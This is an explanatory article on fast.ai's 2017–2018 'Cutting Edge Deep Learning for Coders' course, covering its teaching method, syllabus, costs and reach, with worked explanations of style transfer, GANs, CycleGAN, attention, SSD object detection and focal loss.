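# fast.ai's "Cutting Edge Deep Learning for Coders" and the spread of deep learning skills

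## What was the course, and who was it for?

"Cutting Edge Deep Learning for Coders" was the second half of a free deep learning course from fast.ai, a small research and teaching organisation. Jeremy Howard taught it as seven evening classes in early 2017 and again, with new material, in spring 2018, and fast.ai later put the recordings online. The students were mostly working programmers. In the introductory half, "Practical Deep Learning for Coders" (Part 1), they had learned to apply methods that already worked reliably. In Part 2 they studied recent research papers on generating images, translating text and finding objects in photographs, so that they could later read and implement new papers without a teacher.

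### Deep learning around 2016

Deep learning gets a computer to do a task by adjusting numbers instead of following hand-written rules. The numbers, called weights, sit inside a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic functions. Training needs examples and a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network's output is. For each small batch of examples the computer works out how the loss L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

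w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Howard (2018) summarized this for the class in *Lesson 8*, saying that once you pick a loss function that scores how well the model does your task and a reasonably flexible network, "you're kind of done".

Most deep learning at the time used one of two families of network. A convolutional network handles images by sliding small pattern detectors across the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and colour gradients, and its later ones to things like eyes or fur. A recurrent network, most commonly an LSTM, reads a sequence, usually text, one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The transformer, which has since replaced recurrent networks for most language work, came out in mid-2017 and had no lesson in either edition of Part 2. Both convolutional and recurrent networks need enormous numbers of multiplications,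 so people train them on GPUs, graphics chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. The memory on the card limits how many examples fit into a batch.

Training a good image network from scratch took a huge labelled collection such as ImageNet and a lot of GPU time. Transfer learning avoids most of that. You take a network already trained on a large general dataset and replace its last layer or so with a few new layers that have random weights. You train only the new layers on your much smaller dataset, then fine-tune the whole network by training it a bit further if that helps. The edge and texture detectors carry over, so only the last step, from features to answer, is new. Howard called transfer learning the most important thing to know for using deep learning well. He thought it ridiculous that nearly all courses and papers began from random weights, since somebody has almost always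 trained a model on vaguely similar data.

Few people outside the big companies could do any of this. Deep learning at Google had grown from a single research team at the start of 2012 to roughly 1,200 projects by late 2015. Howard (2016), in *A unique path to deep learning expertise*, wrote that start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area were selling for $5 million to $10 million per deep learning expert on staff. In a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The End of Finetuning*, he recalled that everybody thought the way in was a PhD in mathematics or computer science, ideally from one of about five laboratories. When he and his co-founder asked people in those laboratories how they got good results, the answer was "a box of tricks that aren't published", which you had to join a lab to learn. There was also little software, and the hardware was awkward to rent and set up.

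That is a founder's recollection, seven years later, of the problem his own organisation set out to solve, and he acknowledges in the same interview that some PhD courses had put their lectures online. But it is consistent with his complaints from the time. While preparing the first Part 2 class in 2017, he looked for working translation code, and every example he found had major problems. Even the official TensorFlow tutorial left out a component he considered essential, a lowest layer that processes the sentence in both directions. Other people's code often processed one example at a time, which wastes the GPU, or fell far short of the accuracy in the paper it was supposed to reproduce.

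### fast.ai and how it taught

Howard had been president of Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, and had then founded Enlitic, which applied deep learning to medical diagnosis. Rachel Thomas had a PhD in mathematics and had worked as a data scientist at Uber and as a programming teacher. They started fast.ai in October 2016. In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) argued that a field's own experts know which problems matter and hold the data, so they should be able to use deep learning themselves instead of depending on a small group of mathematicians. The course was meant to do the first of four jobs he listed for the organisation: training more practitioners. The others were automating the tools, building software that shows what a model is doing, and producing example applications in neglected areas.

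The course began as a two-and-a-half-hour Monday evening class at the University of San Francisco's Data Institute. People applied with a résumé. Howard and Thomas gave their teaching fees to a charity that treats cataract blindness. Students in the room got recordings the next day, and everyone else got free access to the videos, the code and a discussion forum after the class had ended. fast.ai also opened some live classes to people who could not come to San Francisco or could not pay. Before the 2018 edition of Part 1 went public, 600 students from a diversity fellowship, an international fellowship and the in-person class had worked through a preview of it.

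The course taught material in the opposite order to a university course. *About this course*, a page on the 2018 course site, describes the teaching as "top down". Students use deep learning on their own problems in the first week and start to learn why it works in the second. Thomas took the idea from the education researcher David Perkins, who points out that children see a whole game of baseball before batting practice. For example, Howard first built a recurrent network in three lines with a high-level library, then assembled it himself without the library, and then wrote all of it in plain Python.

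The lessons came as Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with code that runs in place. Howard warned that students could easily run a whole notebook and learn nothing. He advised them to try to rebuild each lesson in an empty notebook, looking at the original when stuck but never copying and pasting. He thought a student who could solve the detection problem starting from an empty notebook, even on the same data, had understood it.

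Part 2 used the same method as Part 1 but covered less settled material. In *Lesson 8*, Howard (2017) told the class that in Part 1 he had taught recipes he knew to work, and that he had no more of those. Part 2 would cover material that neither he nor anyone else had quite figured out, and for homework students would pick one loose end and investigate it. He thought much of that homework would produce something nobody had written down before. Trying a published method on a different kind of skin lesion would count, since he didn't mean new theory. He wanted students who were already good at something else, and the class had included people from meteorology, drug design and goat dairy farming.

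### The two editions

The syllabus changed with the field, sometimes within weeks. In *Practical Deep Learning Part 2*, a plan published six weeks before the first class, Howard (2017) promised to cover reinforcement learning (training by reward) and detecting several objects in one image. The published course had no lesson on either. He had meant to open with translation but changed his mind when, in the last few weeks before the class, Google released better tools for recurrent networks and a new paper on image generation appeared.

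| | 2017 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Online | July 2017 | 7 May 2018 |
| Main software | TensorFlow with Keras, some PyTorch | PyTorch and fastai |
| Lesson 8 | Style transfer | Detecting the largest object |
| Lesson 9 | Generative models, super-resolution | Detecting many objects |
| Lesson 10 | Joint text-and-image models, GANs | Transfer learning for text |
| Lesson 11 | Memory networks, clustering on a GPU | Translation with attention |
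| Lesson 12 | Attention | Network design, GANs |
| Lesson 13 | Translation, DenseNets | CycleGAN, data ethics, style transfer |
| Lesson 14 | Time series and tables, segmentation | Super-resolution, segmentation |

Style transfer repaints a photo in the style of a given painting, and super-resolution sharpens a blurry one. A GAN pairs a network that generates images with one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. CycleGAN, a variant, can turn horses in photos into zebras without training on matched pairs of photos. Segmentation labels every pixel of an image. Memory networks answer questions about a short story, and attention lets a translation model give more weight to the source words that matter for the word it is producing.

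About half the topics appear in both columns. The largest addition in 2018 was object detection, drawing a box around each object and naming it, which took up the first two lessons. Howard (2018) reported in *Launching Cutting Edge Deep Learning for Coders* that most students found the second of these lessons the hardest in the course, because it has so many parts that must fit together. Transfer learning for text was also new. Howard dropped time series and tabular data because he had already taught everything he knew about them.

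Part 1 had used Theano, an early library with few concepts to learn. For the 2017 sequel Howard moved to Google's TensorFlow because it had better tools for deploying models to customers, though he criticized its interface at length. In both libraries, the programmer had to describe the whole calculation before running it, which made ordinary "if" statements and loops inside a model very hard to write. PyTorch, a Facebook library that had been public for about a month, didn't have this problem, and Howard got his translation model working only after he switched to it. By 2018 the whole course ran on PyTorch and fastai, the library fast.ai had built on top of it.

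### What students needed

In the 2018 launch post, Howard said the course required only high-school mathematics and one year of coding. On the course page, fast.ai told students to finish Part 1 first or already know its contents, which were convolutional and recurrent networks, the standard training algorithms, data augmentation (making extra training examples by flipping or cropping existing ones), PyTorch, and the numerical library NumPy. The 2017 page had the same list with Keras in place of PyTorch. The two statements are consistent if Howard meant the course as a whole, with school mathematics and a year of coding as the requirements for Part 1, and Part 1 as the requirement for Part 2. A year of coding was still rather little preparation, since Howard told the 2018 class that he would assume confident object-oriented Python and that anyone without it should study it alongside the course.

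Class Central's *Cutting Edge Deep Learning For Coders*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the 2017 course page, lists around 20 hours of lessons and about 10 hours of work a week for seven weeks. The launch posts put the video closer to 15 hours. Either way, the total is around 70 hours, less than two working weeks.

Hardware was the only real cost. In early 2017 students rented a GPU machine from Amazon, the P2, at 90 cents an hour, and Howard knew that many of them were spending a couple of hundred dollars a month. He urged those with money to spare to build a computer instead. A $550 machine would run about twice as fast, and nearly all the budget should go into the graphics card. That price equals about 610 hours of rental, and a student spending $200 a month would recover it in under three months. A student who used the GPU only during the recommended ten hours a week would have paid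 about $63 for the whole course and would not have needed to build a computer.

A year later, cryptocurrency miners had driven graphics card prices to record highs. Howard now quoted $600 to $700 for a card about three times as fast as the basic cloud machines, and $1,000 to $1,500 for a complete computer. Cloud rental had fallen to between 60 and 90 cents an hour, and Google's Colab service had begun to offer a slow GPU for free. Howard had written much of the 2018 course on a Windows laptop with 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, in an Australian holiday house that had no internet connection. Students could also work on small machines by using smaller batches or a smaller dataset.

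### How to read a paper

Most of what Part 2 taught existed only in recent papers, so Howard spent part of the first evening on how to read one. Howard, who has a philosophy degree, told the class that papers terrified him, and Thomas, who has a PhD in mathematics, said they still disheartened her. He advised students to read the abstract to find out what problem the paper addresses, then the introduction to see how earlier work tackled it, and then to jump to the experiments near the end to see how well the method performs. It was worth going back to the pseudocode, the step-by-step outline of the algorithm, and trying to get it to run only if the method performed really well. He also suggested looking for a blog post, since somebody may have explained the same thing in plain English.

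Howard taught that readers can skip the theorems in a paper. His example was the paper behind Adam, a popular training algorithm, which includes a page of theorem and corollary proving that the method converges. A practitioner can run the algorithm to see whether it does. Adam itself keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and his students had already built it in a spreadsheet. He said authors include such proofs because conferences like to see theoretical justification.

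To make the notation easier, he suggested learning the Greek alphabet, because "alpha times one plus beta" is much easier to remember than a string of unfamiliar symbols. Many equations also turn out to be familiar, because authors print the formulas for an LSTM or a softmax (the usual function for turning scores into probabilities) every time they use one. Authors also rarely simplify their formulas, so one that fills a page may contain the same sub-expression eight times, where a programmer would have defined it once and given it a name.

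One equation from the 2018 detection lessons shows the whole procedure. It comes from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, a 2017 paper by Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues, and starts from cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is whether a patch of a photo shows a motorbike. The network answers with a probability p, and the label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Textbooks usually write the loss as

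CE = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Since y can only be 0 or 1, one of the two terms always vanishes, so this is really an "if" statement: −log p when the answer is yes, −log(1 − p) when it is no. Lin and colleagues write it that way and then do what Howard said mathematicians never do. They name the repeated part. Let p_t be the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which is p for yes and 1 − p for no. Now CE = −log p_t, and their own invention fits on one line:

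FL = −(1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t

Focal loss is cross-entropy loss multiplied by a new factor. With γ = 2, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 gets a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 and a focal loss of 0.51 × 0.4², or about 0.08. The factor gives less weight to cases the network already has roughly right, which is useful when most patches of most photos are plain background.

This takes little code. The paper uses −1 for the "no" label, but with 0 instead, the definition of p_t becomes `pt = p*y + (1-p)*(1-y)`. PyTorch's cross-entropy function accepts an optional weight for each example, so the class only had to compute (1 − pt)², along with a constant that balances objects against background, and pass it in. The rest of the program didn't change. Howard warned that the example makes the method look better than it is, because he thought the paper was a model of how papers should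 be written and unlike most of them.

### What became of the title

The name lasted for two editions. In 2019 Part 2 became "Deep Learning from the Foundations", and Howard (2019), in *Lesson 8 (2019)*, gave two reasons. So many papers were coming out that he could no longer pick the dozen that students needed, and most were small variations on the same ideas. He had also come to believe that the cutting edge was "about engineering, not about papers", and that the best people stood out by their ability to write code that works properly. So the new course started from matrix multiplication and rebuilt much of fastai and PyTorch by hand. Students still read papers, but now because they needed them to build the library.

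A full rewrite of Part 1 followed in July 2022. In *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, Howard (2022) told students that they needed no special hardware, since free services now covered both training and publishing a model. The sequel, "Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion", is named after the image generator released that summer. Both parts are still free on the course site, *Practical Deep Learning*.

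fast.ai itself joined Answer.AI, a research company that Howard runs, in November 2024. By then it had released no new course for over two years. When fast.ai started, wrote Howard (2024), in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, making AI accessible meant teaching people to train their own models, and chatbots had since made it accessible to people who knew nothing about training. The new course, "How To Solve It With Code", teaches people to program in small steps with an AI model alongside. Its trial run took 1,000 students and closed sign-ups within a day. A year later *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (2025) opened the course and its software platform to the public, for five weeks from November. In 2026 Answer.AI's *Course Details* page listed ten lessons, which students can watch at any time, with office hours and a private discussion group for those who sign up. The subjects include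 coding puzzles, graph algorithms and web programming.

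## How did the main techniques work?

Style transfer, GANs, translation and object detection took up most of the 2018 edition of Part 2. All but translation used a fairly ordinary network, and the new idea was how to score its output. Howard, for instance, introduced GANs as "a different kind of loss function". Translation used the usual cross-entropy loss, and its new idea was attention, a small extra network inside the model.

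### Style transfer

Training normally changes a network's weights. Style transfer leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels of a picture x:

x ← x − η · ∂L/∂x

The loss L is low when the image x shows the same things as a chosen photo in the style of a chosen painting. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) calculated both parts of this loss with VGG, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the loss stopped falling.

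For the first half, the obvious choice is to compare x with the photo pixel by pixel. But every brush stroke changes pixels, so that loss would penalise exactly what the user wants. Gatys and colleagues compared activations instead, meaning the outputs of VGG's pattern detectors. If F_ik is the activation of detector i at position k for the new picture, and P_ik is the same thing for the photo, the content loss is

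L_content = ½ · Σ (F_ik − P_ik)²

They took these activations from a fairly deep layer, which records what the objects are and roughly where they are, but not their exact colours. When Howard tried this loss by itself on a photo of a bird, the result was recognisable as the bird but visibly a different picture. The deeper the layer he used, the less it looked like a bird.

The style loss has to ignore where things are, since nobody wants Van Gogh's moon to turn up in the same corner of their photo. It uses a Gram matrix, which has one entry for each pair of detectors:

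G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Suppose detector 1 responds to thick paint and detector 2 to diagonal strokes, and a tiny painting has only four positions. Detector 1 gives 1, 0, 2, 0 and detector 2 gives 3, 0, 1, 0. Then G_12 = 1·3 + 0·0 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 5. Reordering the four positions doesn't change the sum, so the matrix doesn't record the layout. But if the diagonal strokes were where the paint is thin (0, 3, 0, 1), G_12 would be 0, even though the painting has just as much of each feature. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, which is a good part of what people mean by texture. Each position also covers a small patch of the picture, so the shape of a single brush stroke is preserved.

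With A for the painting's Gram matrix, and N detectors and M positions in layer l, the style loss for that layer and the total loss are

E_l = Σ (G_ij − A_ij)² / (4N²M²)

L = α · L_content + β · Σ_l w_l · E_l

Gatys and colleagues gave five layers equal weight, because early layers capture only fine grain and later ones capture larger strokes. They set the style weight, β, at 1,000 or 10,000 times the content weight, α. If β is too large, the result is Van Gogh texture with hardly any of the photo visible. Howard wondered aloud whether it would be enough to use the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which only measures how active each detector is. A student had already tried it and said it worked most of the time.

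Although the formulas are short, Howard spent days getting his version to train. He fixed it with two changes that aren't in the paper. He blurred the starting noise a little, because real pictures are smoother than noise, and multiplied the loss by 1,000, because the numbers were so small that the computer was rounding them to zero. He also used L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses its last 10 or 20 gradients to estimate how sharply the loss curves. It is a poor choice for training a network's weights but works well for pixels, and his picture took about five seconds.

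That is still slow for video or a phone app, because the method may need hundreds of steps, each with a forward and backward pass through VGG. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, kept essentially the same loss but used it to train a second network that repaints any photo in one pass. They trained it on 80,000 photos, going through the set about twice. It produced similar-looking results about a thousand times faster. However, each network can apply the style of only one painting, whereas the slow method works with any painting straight away.

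For super-resolution, Johnson and colleagues dropped the style loss and used VGG to compare the sharpened image with the true high-resolution one. According to Suenaga's student notes, *fast.ai Deep Learning Part 2 Complete Course Notes*, Howard turned a super-resolution network into a style transfer network in the last lesson of the 2018 course by adding layers at the start that shrink the image and restoring the Gram matrix style loss.

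By 2026, most users had replaced both versions with general image generators, which take a photo and a written description of the style. fast.ai still taught the Gram matrix in *Lesson 20* of its later course on Stable Diffusion.

### GANs

In a GAN, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined a single score V. Training D raises it, and training G lowers it:

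min_G max_D V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means the average over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The score is high when D gives real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0.

Each round of training starts with a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The program adjusts D's weights to raise V while G stays fixed. Then it generates a new batch and adjusts G's weights to lower V while D stays fixed. The gradient passes back through D into G, so G's weights change in the direction that makes D's output less accurate.

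Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has one solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, D outputs ½ for every image, and V equals log ½ + log ½ = −log 4. But the proof that training reaches this solution assumes networks of unlimited flexibility and a D that reaches its best possible answer at every step, and real training has neither. Twelve years later, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes the usual training methods as practical ones that do not solve the game exactly.

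In practice GANs were unstable, and the 2014 paper already gave one reason. Early in training the generated images are obviously fake, so the discriminator D rejects them with near certainty and the generator G gets almost no gradient. The last step in D converts a raw score s into a probability, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. When D gives a fake a probability of 0.01, the slope is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained G to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))), because the slope is then 1 − D, or 0.99 in the same case.

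The other problem, mode collapse, can occur when G trains too long against an unchanged D. G then maps nearly all its random inputs to the few images that currently fool D. In *Lesson 12*, Howard pointed out that it's easy to notice if a GAN makes only three different bedrooms, but nobody would spot it by eye if there were 10,000. People also might not notice if the generator had memorised its training photos. He said most papers did a poor job of checking for either problem.

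The class built the Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues had published in 2017. It replaces the discriminator with a critic f that outputs a plain score instead of a probability. The critic's weights w change to widen the gap between the average score of real images and that of fakes:

max_w E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise E[f(G(z))]. The loss has no logarithm or squashing step that could flatten out, so G can still get a useful gradient when its images are terrible. With the right limits on f, the largest possible gap between f's average outputs on real and generated images is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other.

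Those limits matter because the critic could otherwise widen the gap just by scaling up all its scores. For example, if a critic has a single weight w that multiplies a feature averaging 3 in real images and 1 in fakes, the gap is 2w, which grows without limit as w grows. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by clipping the weights. After each update, the program resets any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01. This took one line in the class's code, and Howard called it the key contribution. He told students they could skip the mathematics behind it unless they got seriously into GANs. A later version of the method penalises steep gradients instead of clipping weights.

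The GAN's critic trained for five steps for each step the generator took, because the generator can't learn from a critic that can't yet tell real images from fake ones. After two passes through a set of bedroom photos shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, only some of the output looked a lot like bedrooms. Howard told the class that he was not an expert practitioner in GANs and that they were not quite proven to be useful for anything yet.

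### CycleGAN

CycleGAN, by Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues (2017), was the GAN variant that impressed him most. It can learn to turn horses into zebras from separate sets of horse and zebra photos, which matters because nobody has matched photos of the same animal in the same pose as both.

It has two generators. G turns a horse photo x into a zebra photo, and F turns a zebra photo y into a horse photo. Two discriminators, D_X for horses and D_Y for zebras, judge the results. With only these parts, G could ignore its input and produce any convincing zebra. So the loss has another term, which compares each photo with what comes back after a round trip:

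L_cycle = E[ |F(G(x)) − x| ] + E[ |G(F(y)) − y| ]

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ · L_cycle

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels, and λ sets the weight of the round-trip error. F's only input is the fake zebra, so it can rebuild the original horse, with its pose and its field, only if G kept that information in the picture. G can do this most easily by changing the coat and leaving the rest alone.

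The loss does not quite guarantee this. If G also flipped every picture left to right and F flipped it back, the round trip would still be perfect and the mirrored zebra would look just as real. The method relies on the network learning the simplest mapping first, which it generally does for horses and zebras.

By 2026, diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, had replaced GANs for most image generation. Editing models that follow written instructions had also replaced CycleGAN.

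### Translation with attention

A seq2seq model that translates French into English has two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the French sentence word by word and updates its state, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each word. In the original design, the decoder receives only the encoder's last state and generates the whole English sentence from it. At each step, the decoder outputs a probability for every word in the English vocabulary. The program picks the most likely word, feeds it back in as the next input, and continues until the sentence ends.

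The last state is the same size for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty, which is a problem for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave a model of this kind a long English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The French translation began correctly but ended by saying that the admission depended on the doctor's state of health.

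They let the decoder look back at all the encoder's states instead of only the last one. Call the encoder's state at source word j h_j, and the decoder's state just before it writes word i s_(i−1). A small network a scores how relevant each source word is to the next output word, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

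c_i = Σ_j α_ij · h_j

The context vector c_i is a weighted average of the encoder's states, and the decoder gets a new one for every word it produces. If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first word contributes most but the others still have some influence. The weights also let the model handle differences in word order. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", most of the weight went to "Area" first and then moved backwards through the phrase. This encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so each h_j reflects the words before and after it.

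Bahdanau and colleagues compared models with and without attention on a standard English–French translation test. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which still beat the model without attention. The best older system, built from tables of phrases, scored 33.30, and the attention model matched it only on sentences that contained no unknown words.

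The class translated in the other direction, from French to English, using about 50,000 French questions and their English versions. The attention network was trained with the rest of the model on a single cross-entropy loss for the English words. It learned useful weights because they lowered that loss, without any code specifying which words to focus on.

Howard also taught teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the decoder the correct previous word during training instead of the word the decoder just output. Without it, an untrained decoder outputs random words and bases its next predictions on them. The class used teacher forcing almost always at first, then less and less often, and stopped after ten passes through the data, because the correct words aren't available when translating new text. Teacher forcing was one of the main reasons Howard switched to PyTorch.

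The simplest model reached a loss of 3.58. Teacher forcing lowered it to 3.49, and adding attention lowered it further to 3.37. Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the total drop is roughly the difference between choosing at random among 36 words and choosing among 29. Howard needed about a dozen attempts to get attention working. The broken versions ran without errors but gave every word equal weight, which left the model's performance unchanged. He discovered the problem by plotting the weights.

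Attention computes a weight for every pair of source and output words, which Bahdanau and colleagues thought acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words. The transformer kept attention but dropped the recurrent networks. It is the basis of the large language models that do most machine translation in 2026.

### Object detection

A photo may contain one object or twenty, but a network always outputs the same number of values. RStudio's *Concepts in object detection* (2018) explains that the most precise detectors at the time handled this in two steps, first picking out promising regions and then classifying each one. Part 2 taught the single-pass alternative, SSD, which Wei Liu and colleagues had introduced in 2015.

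SSD covers the image with fixed rectangles called anchor boxes. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for each class of object and four numbers that give the predicted box's position and size relative to the anchor. Howard began with 20 classes and 16 anchors in a four-by-four grid.

To calculate a loss, the program has to decide which anchor should answer for which object. It measures the overlap between each anchor and each true box as

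IoU = area of intersection / area of union

Each object is matched to the anchor that overlaps it most. Any other anchor with an overlap above 0.5 is also matched to that object, and the rest count as background. In Howard's example, a photo of a chair, a dining table and a sofa, 13 of the 16 anchors were background.

After the matching, the loss is simple:

L = L_class + L_box

L_box is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true box coordinates. It covers only the matched anchors, because background has no correct box. L_class is cross-entropy over all the anchors. Many people treated background as one more class, but Howard thought "none of these 20 things" was too hard a category to learn. He used a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and counted 20 noes as background.

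Sixteen equal squares aren't enough, because an object that fills the whole photo has an overlap of only 1/16 with any of them. So the class added a two-by-two grid and a single cell for the whole image, and gave each cell three sizes and three shapes of anchor, for a total of 21 × 9 = 189 anchors. The full SSD has 8,732, according to DevPath's *SSD (2015)*. Several anchors usually detect the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, finds pairs of boxes that overlap heavily and have the same label, and keeps only the one with the higher confidence score. This step can delete a real object standing close to another of the same kind, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

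YOLOv3, which Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi released in 2018, works along similar lines, with anchors on grids of three sizes. In *Lesson 12* the class rebuilt the main part of its network, Darknet, from blocks that add their input back to their output:

output = x + conv₃ₓ₃(conv₁ₓ₁(x))

The first convolution halves the number of channels (the separate feature maps in a layer) and the second restores it. With 64 channels, the pair has about 20,000 weights, compared with about 74,000 for two full three-by-three convolutions. Howard preferred wider blocks with fewer layers because a GPU can't start one layer until it has finished the previous one.

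### Why focal loss mattered

Adding more anchors made the background problem worse. Most small anchors contain sky or road, so predicting "background" for them is nearly always correct. Howard's detector found large birds and people, but in one photo it gave no box even a 10% chance of containing a clearly visible motorbike.

The focal loss of Lin and colleagues, with its extra factor (1 − p_t)^γ, fixes this. With γ = 2 and no class weighting:

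| Probability given to the correct answer | Cross-entropy | Factor | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 (hard) | 2.30 | 0.81 | 1.87 |

Focal loss cuts the easy example's loss by 99% and the hard one's by only 19%. Suppose that 8,722 of SSD's 8,732 anchors in an image are easy background, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other ten are objects, where it gives the correct class 0.1. Counting one loss per anchor, the background losses under cross-entropy add up to 919 and the object losses to 23, about 2% of the total. Training would mostly make the network more confident about background it already classifies correctly. Under focal loss, the background losses add up to 9.2 and the object losses to 18.7, two thirds of the total.

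SSD had dealt with the same imbalance by training on only the worst-scoring background anchors, a selection that focal loss makes unnecessary. When Howard switched to focal loss, using γ = 2 and the paper's class weight of 0.25, the model detected the motorbike, but with a probability of only 0.16, and some other boxes were still in the wrong place.

As of 2026, most new object detectors don't use anchor boxes. Many follow DETR, a 2020 design in which a transformer outputs a set of boxes directly and doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

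## Did it carry research techniques beyond academia?

fast.ai claimed that working programmers could learn current research methods without joining a university or a big laboratory. The lesson dates show how soon the course taught new papers, and the viewing figures give a rough idea of its audience. To find out whether anyone could use the methods afterwards, you have to look at what students built and where they went next.

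### How soon the course taught new papers

*Diversity and International Fellowships for Deep Learning Part 2* (Thomas, 2017) announced classes on Monday evenings from 27 February to 10 April 2017, which gives seven Mondays for seven lessons. A student's forum post, *Study group on Tuesday, 03/07, in SF for Lesson 9* (Fortuner, 2017), fits this timetable, since lesson 9 would have fallen on the evening before. The 2018 classes also ran on seven Mondays, from 19 March to 30 April. The lag below is the number of calendar months from a paper's first appearance online to the class.

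| Technique | Paper | Class | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | 27 March 2017 | 30 |
| SSD | December 2015 | 26 March 2018 | 27 |
| Style transfer | August 2015 | 27 February 2017 | 18 |
| CycleGAN | March 2017 | 23 April 2018 | 13 |
| Focal loss | August 2017 | 26 March 2018 | 7 |
| YOLOv3 | April 2018 | 16 April 2018 | 0 |

The three papers with the longest lags came out before fast.ai existed. The other three reached the class within about a year, and YOLOv3 took eight days. Online viewers waited longer in 2017, when the videos came out more than three months after the last class, than in 2018, when they waited a week.

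The lag is short, but all six papers were free to read from the day they appeared, so it measures only how long programmers waited for Howard to explain them. A lesson on focal loss also doesn't prove that anyone later used it.

### How many people watched

By July 2017, tens of thousands of people had viewed Part 1. After the autumn 2017 class, Howard wrote in *Making neural nets uncool again*, a guest post for Amazon, that there were over 100,000 online students. The Economist gave the same figure in October 2018. The fast.ai forum had about 18,000 users at the time, according to a forum thread titled *in The Economist!*. *A new edition* (2022) reported over six million video views and "hundreds of thousands" of students across all the courses by July 2022.

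None of these numbers is for Part 2, and none measures completion. YouTube's view count for *Lesson 10* (2018), which stood at 41,776, is a better guide to Part 2's audience. Some of those views must be repeats or come from people who left early, so probably well below 40,000 people watched the whole lesson.

Anyone could watch fast.ai's courses without registering, so there is no completion rate for them, but few people finish free online courses. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that about 3% of participants in MIT's and Harvard's online courses finished them in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. If 3% also held for the 100,000 students of Part 1, about 3,000 would have finished it. The rate for Part 2 may have been lower because it was harder.

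Far fewer people had a teacher and weekly deadlines. The 2017 classroom version of Part 2 cost $1,500, according to *Announcing Practical Deep Learning Part 2*, and the first Part 1 class had about 100 attendees. The autumn 2017 class had 120 students in the room and 400 remote fellows. They probably finished at a higher rate than the online viewers, but fast.ai had picked the fellows from a pool of applicants.

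Surveys don't help much either. *Data Science Is Full of Newbies*, a summary of Kaggle's 2020 survey, reports that most of the 2,675 employed data scientists who answered had less than three years of machine learning experience. Many people were clearly entering the field, but those figures don't separate fast.ai students from anyone else.

### DAWNBench

The best evidence that students could use research methods comes from DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University ran until 20 April 2018. Entrants had to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time or at the lowest cost. The target was 94% for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, the correct label had to be among the network's top five predictions for 93% of the test photos. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, Howard (2018) wrote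 that, ten days before the deadline, he and a daily study group of students decided to enter.

They wanted to try super-convergence, a method from Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Smith slowly raised the learning rate to a far higher value than usual and then lowered it again, while moving the momentum in the opposite direction. Momentum, β, is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next one:

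v ← β · v + ∂L/∂w

w ← w − η · v

If the gradient stays the same, the steps build up to 1/(1 − β) times their original size, which is ten times with β = 0.9 and five times with β = 0.8. Lowering β while η is high therefore keeps the steps from growing too large. The high learning rate makes it harder for the network to overfit (fit the training images at the expense of new ones), and training takes far fewer passes through the data.

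Smith had found that training this way was five to ten times faster. But no journal or conference had accepted the paper, and no major library included the method. Howard discussed it in class, and within 24 hours a student, Sylvain Gugger, had written a working version for fastai.

In January the best CIFAR-10 entry took 1 hour 8 minutes on a single V100, then Nvidia's top GPU. With super-convergence, the same type of network took about 15 minutes, and a smaller one took 10. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student working independently, got down to 5 minutes 41 seconds, twelve times faster than the January entry, on the same type of Amazon machine.

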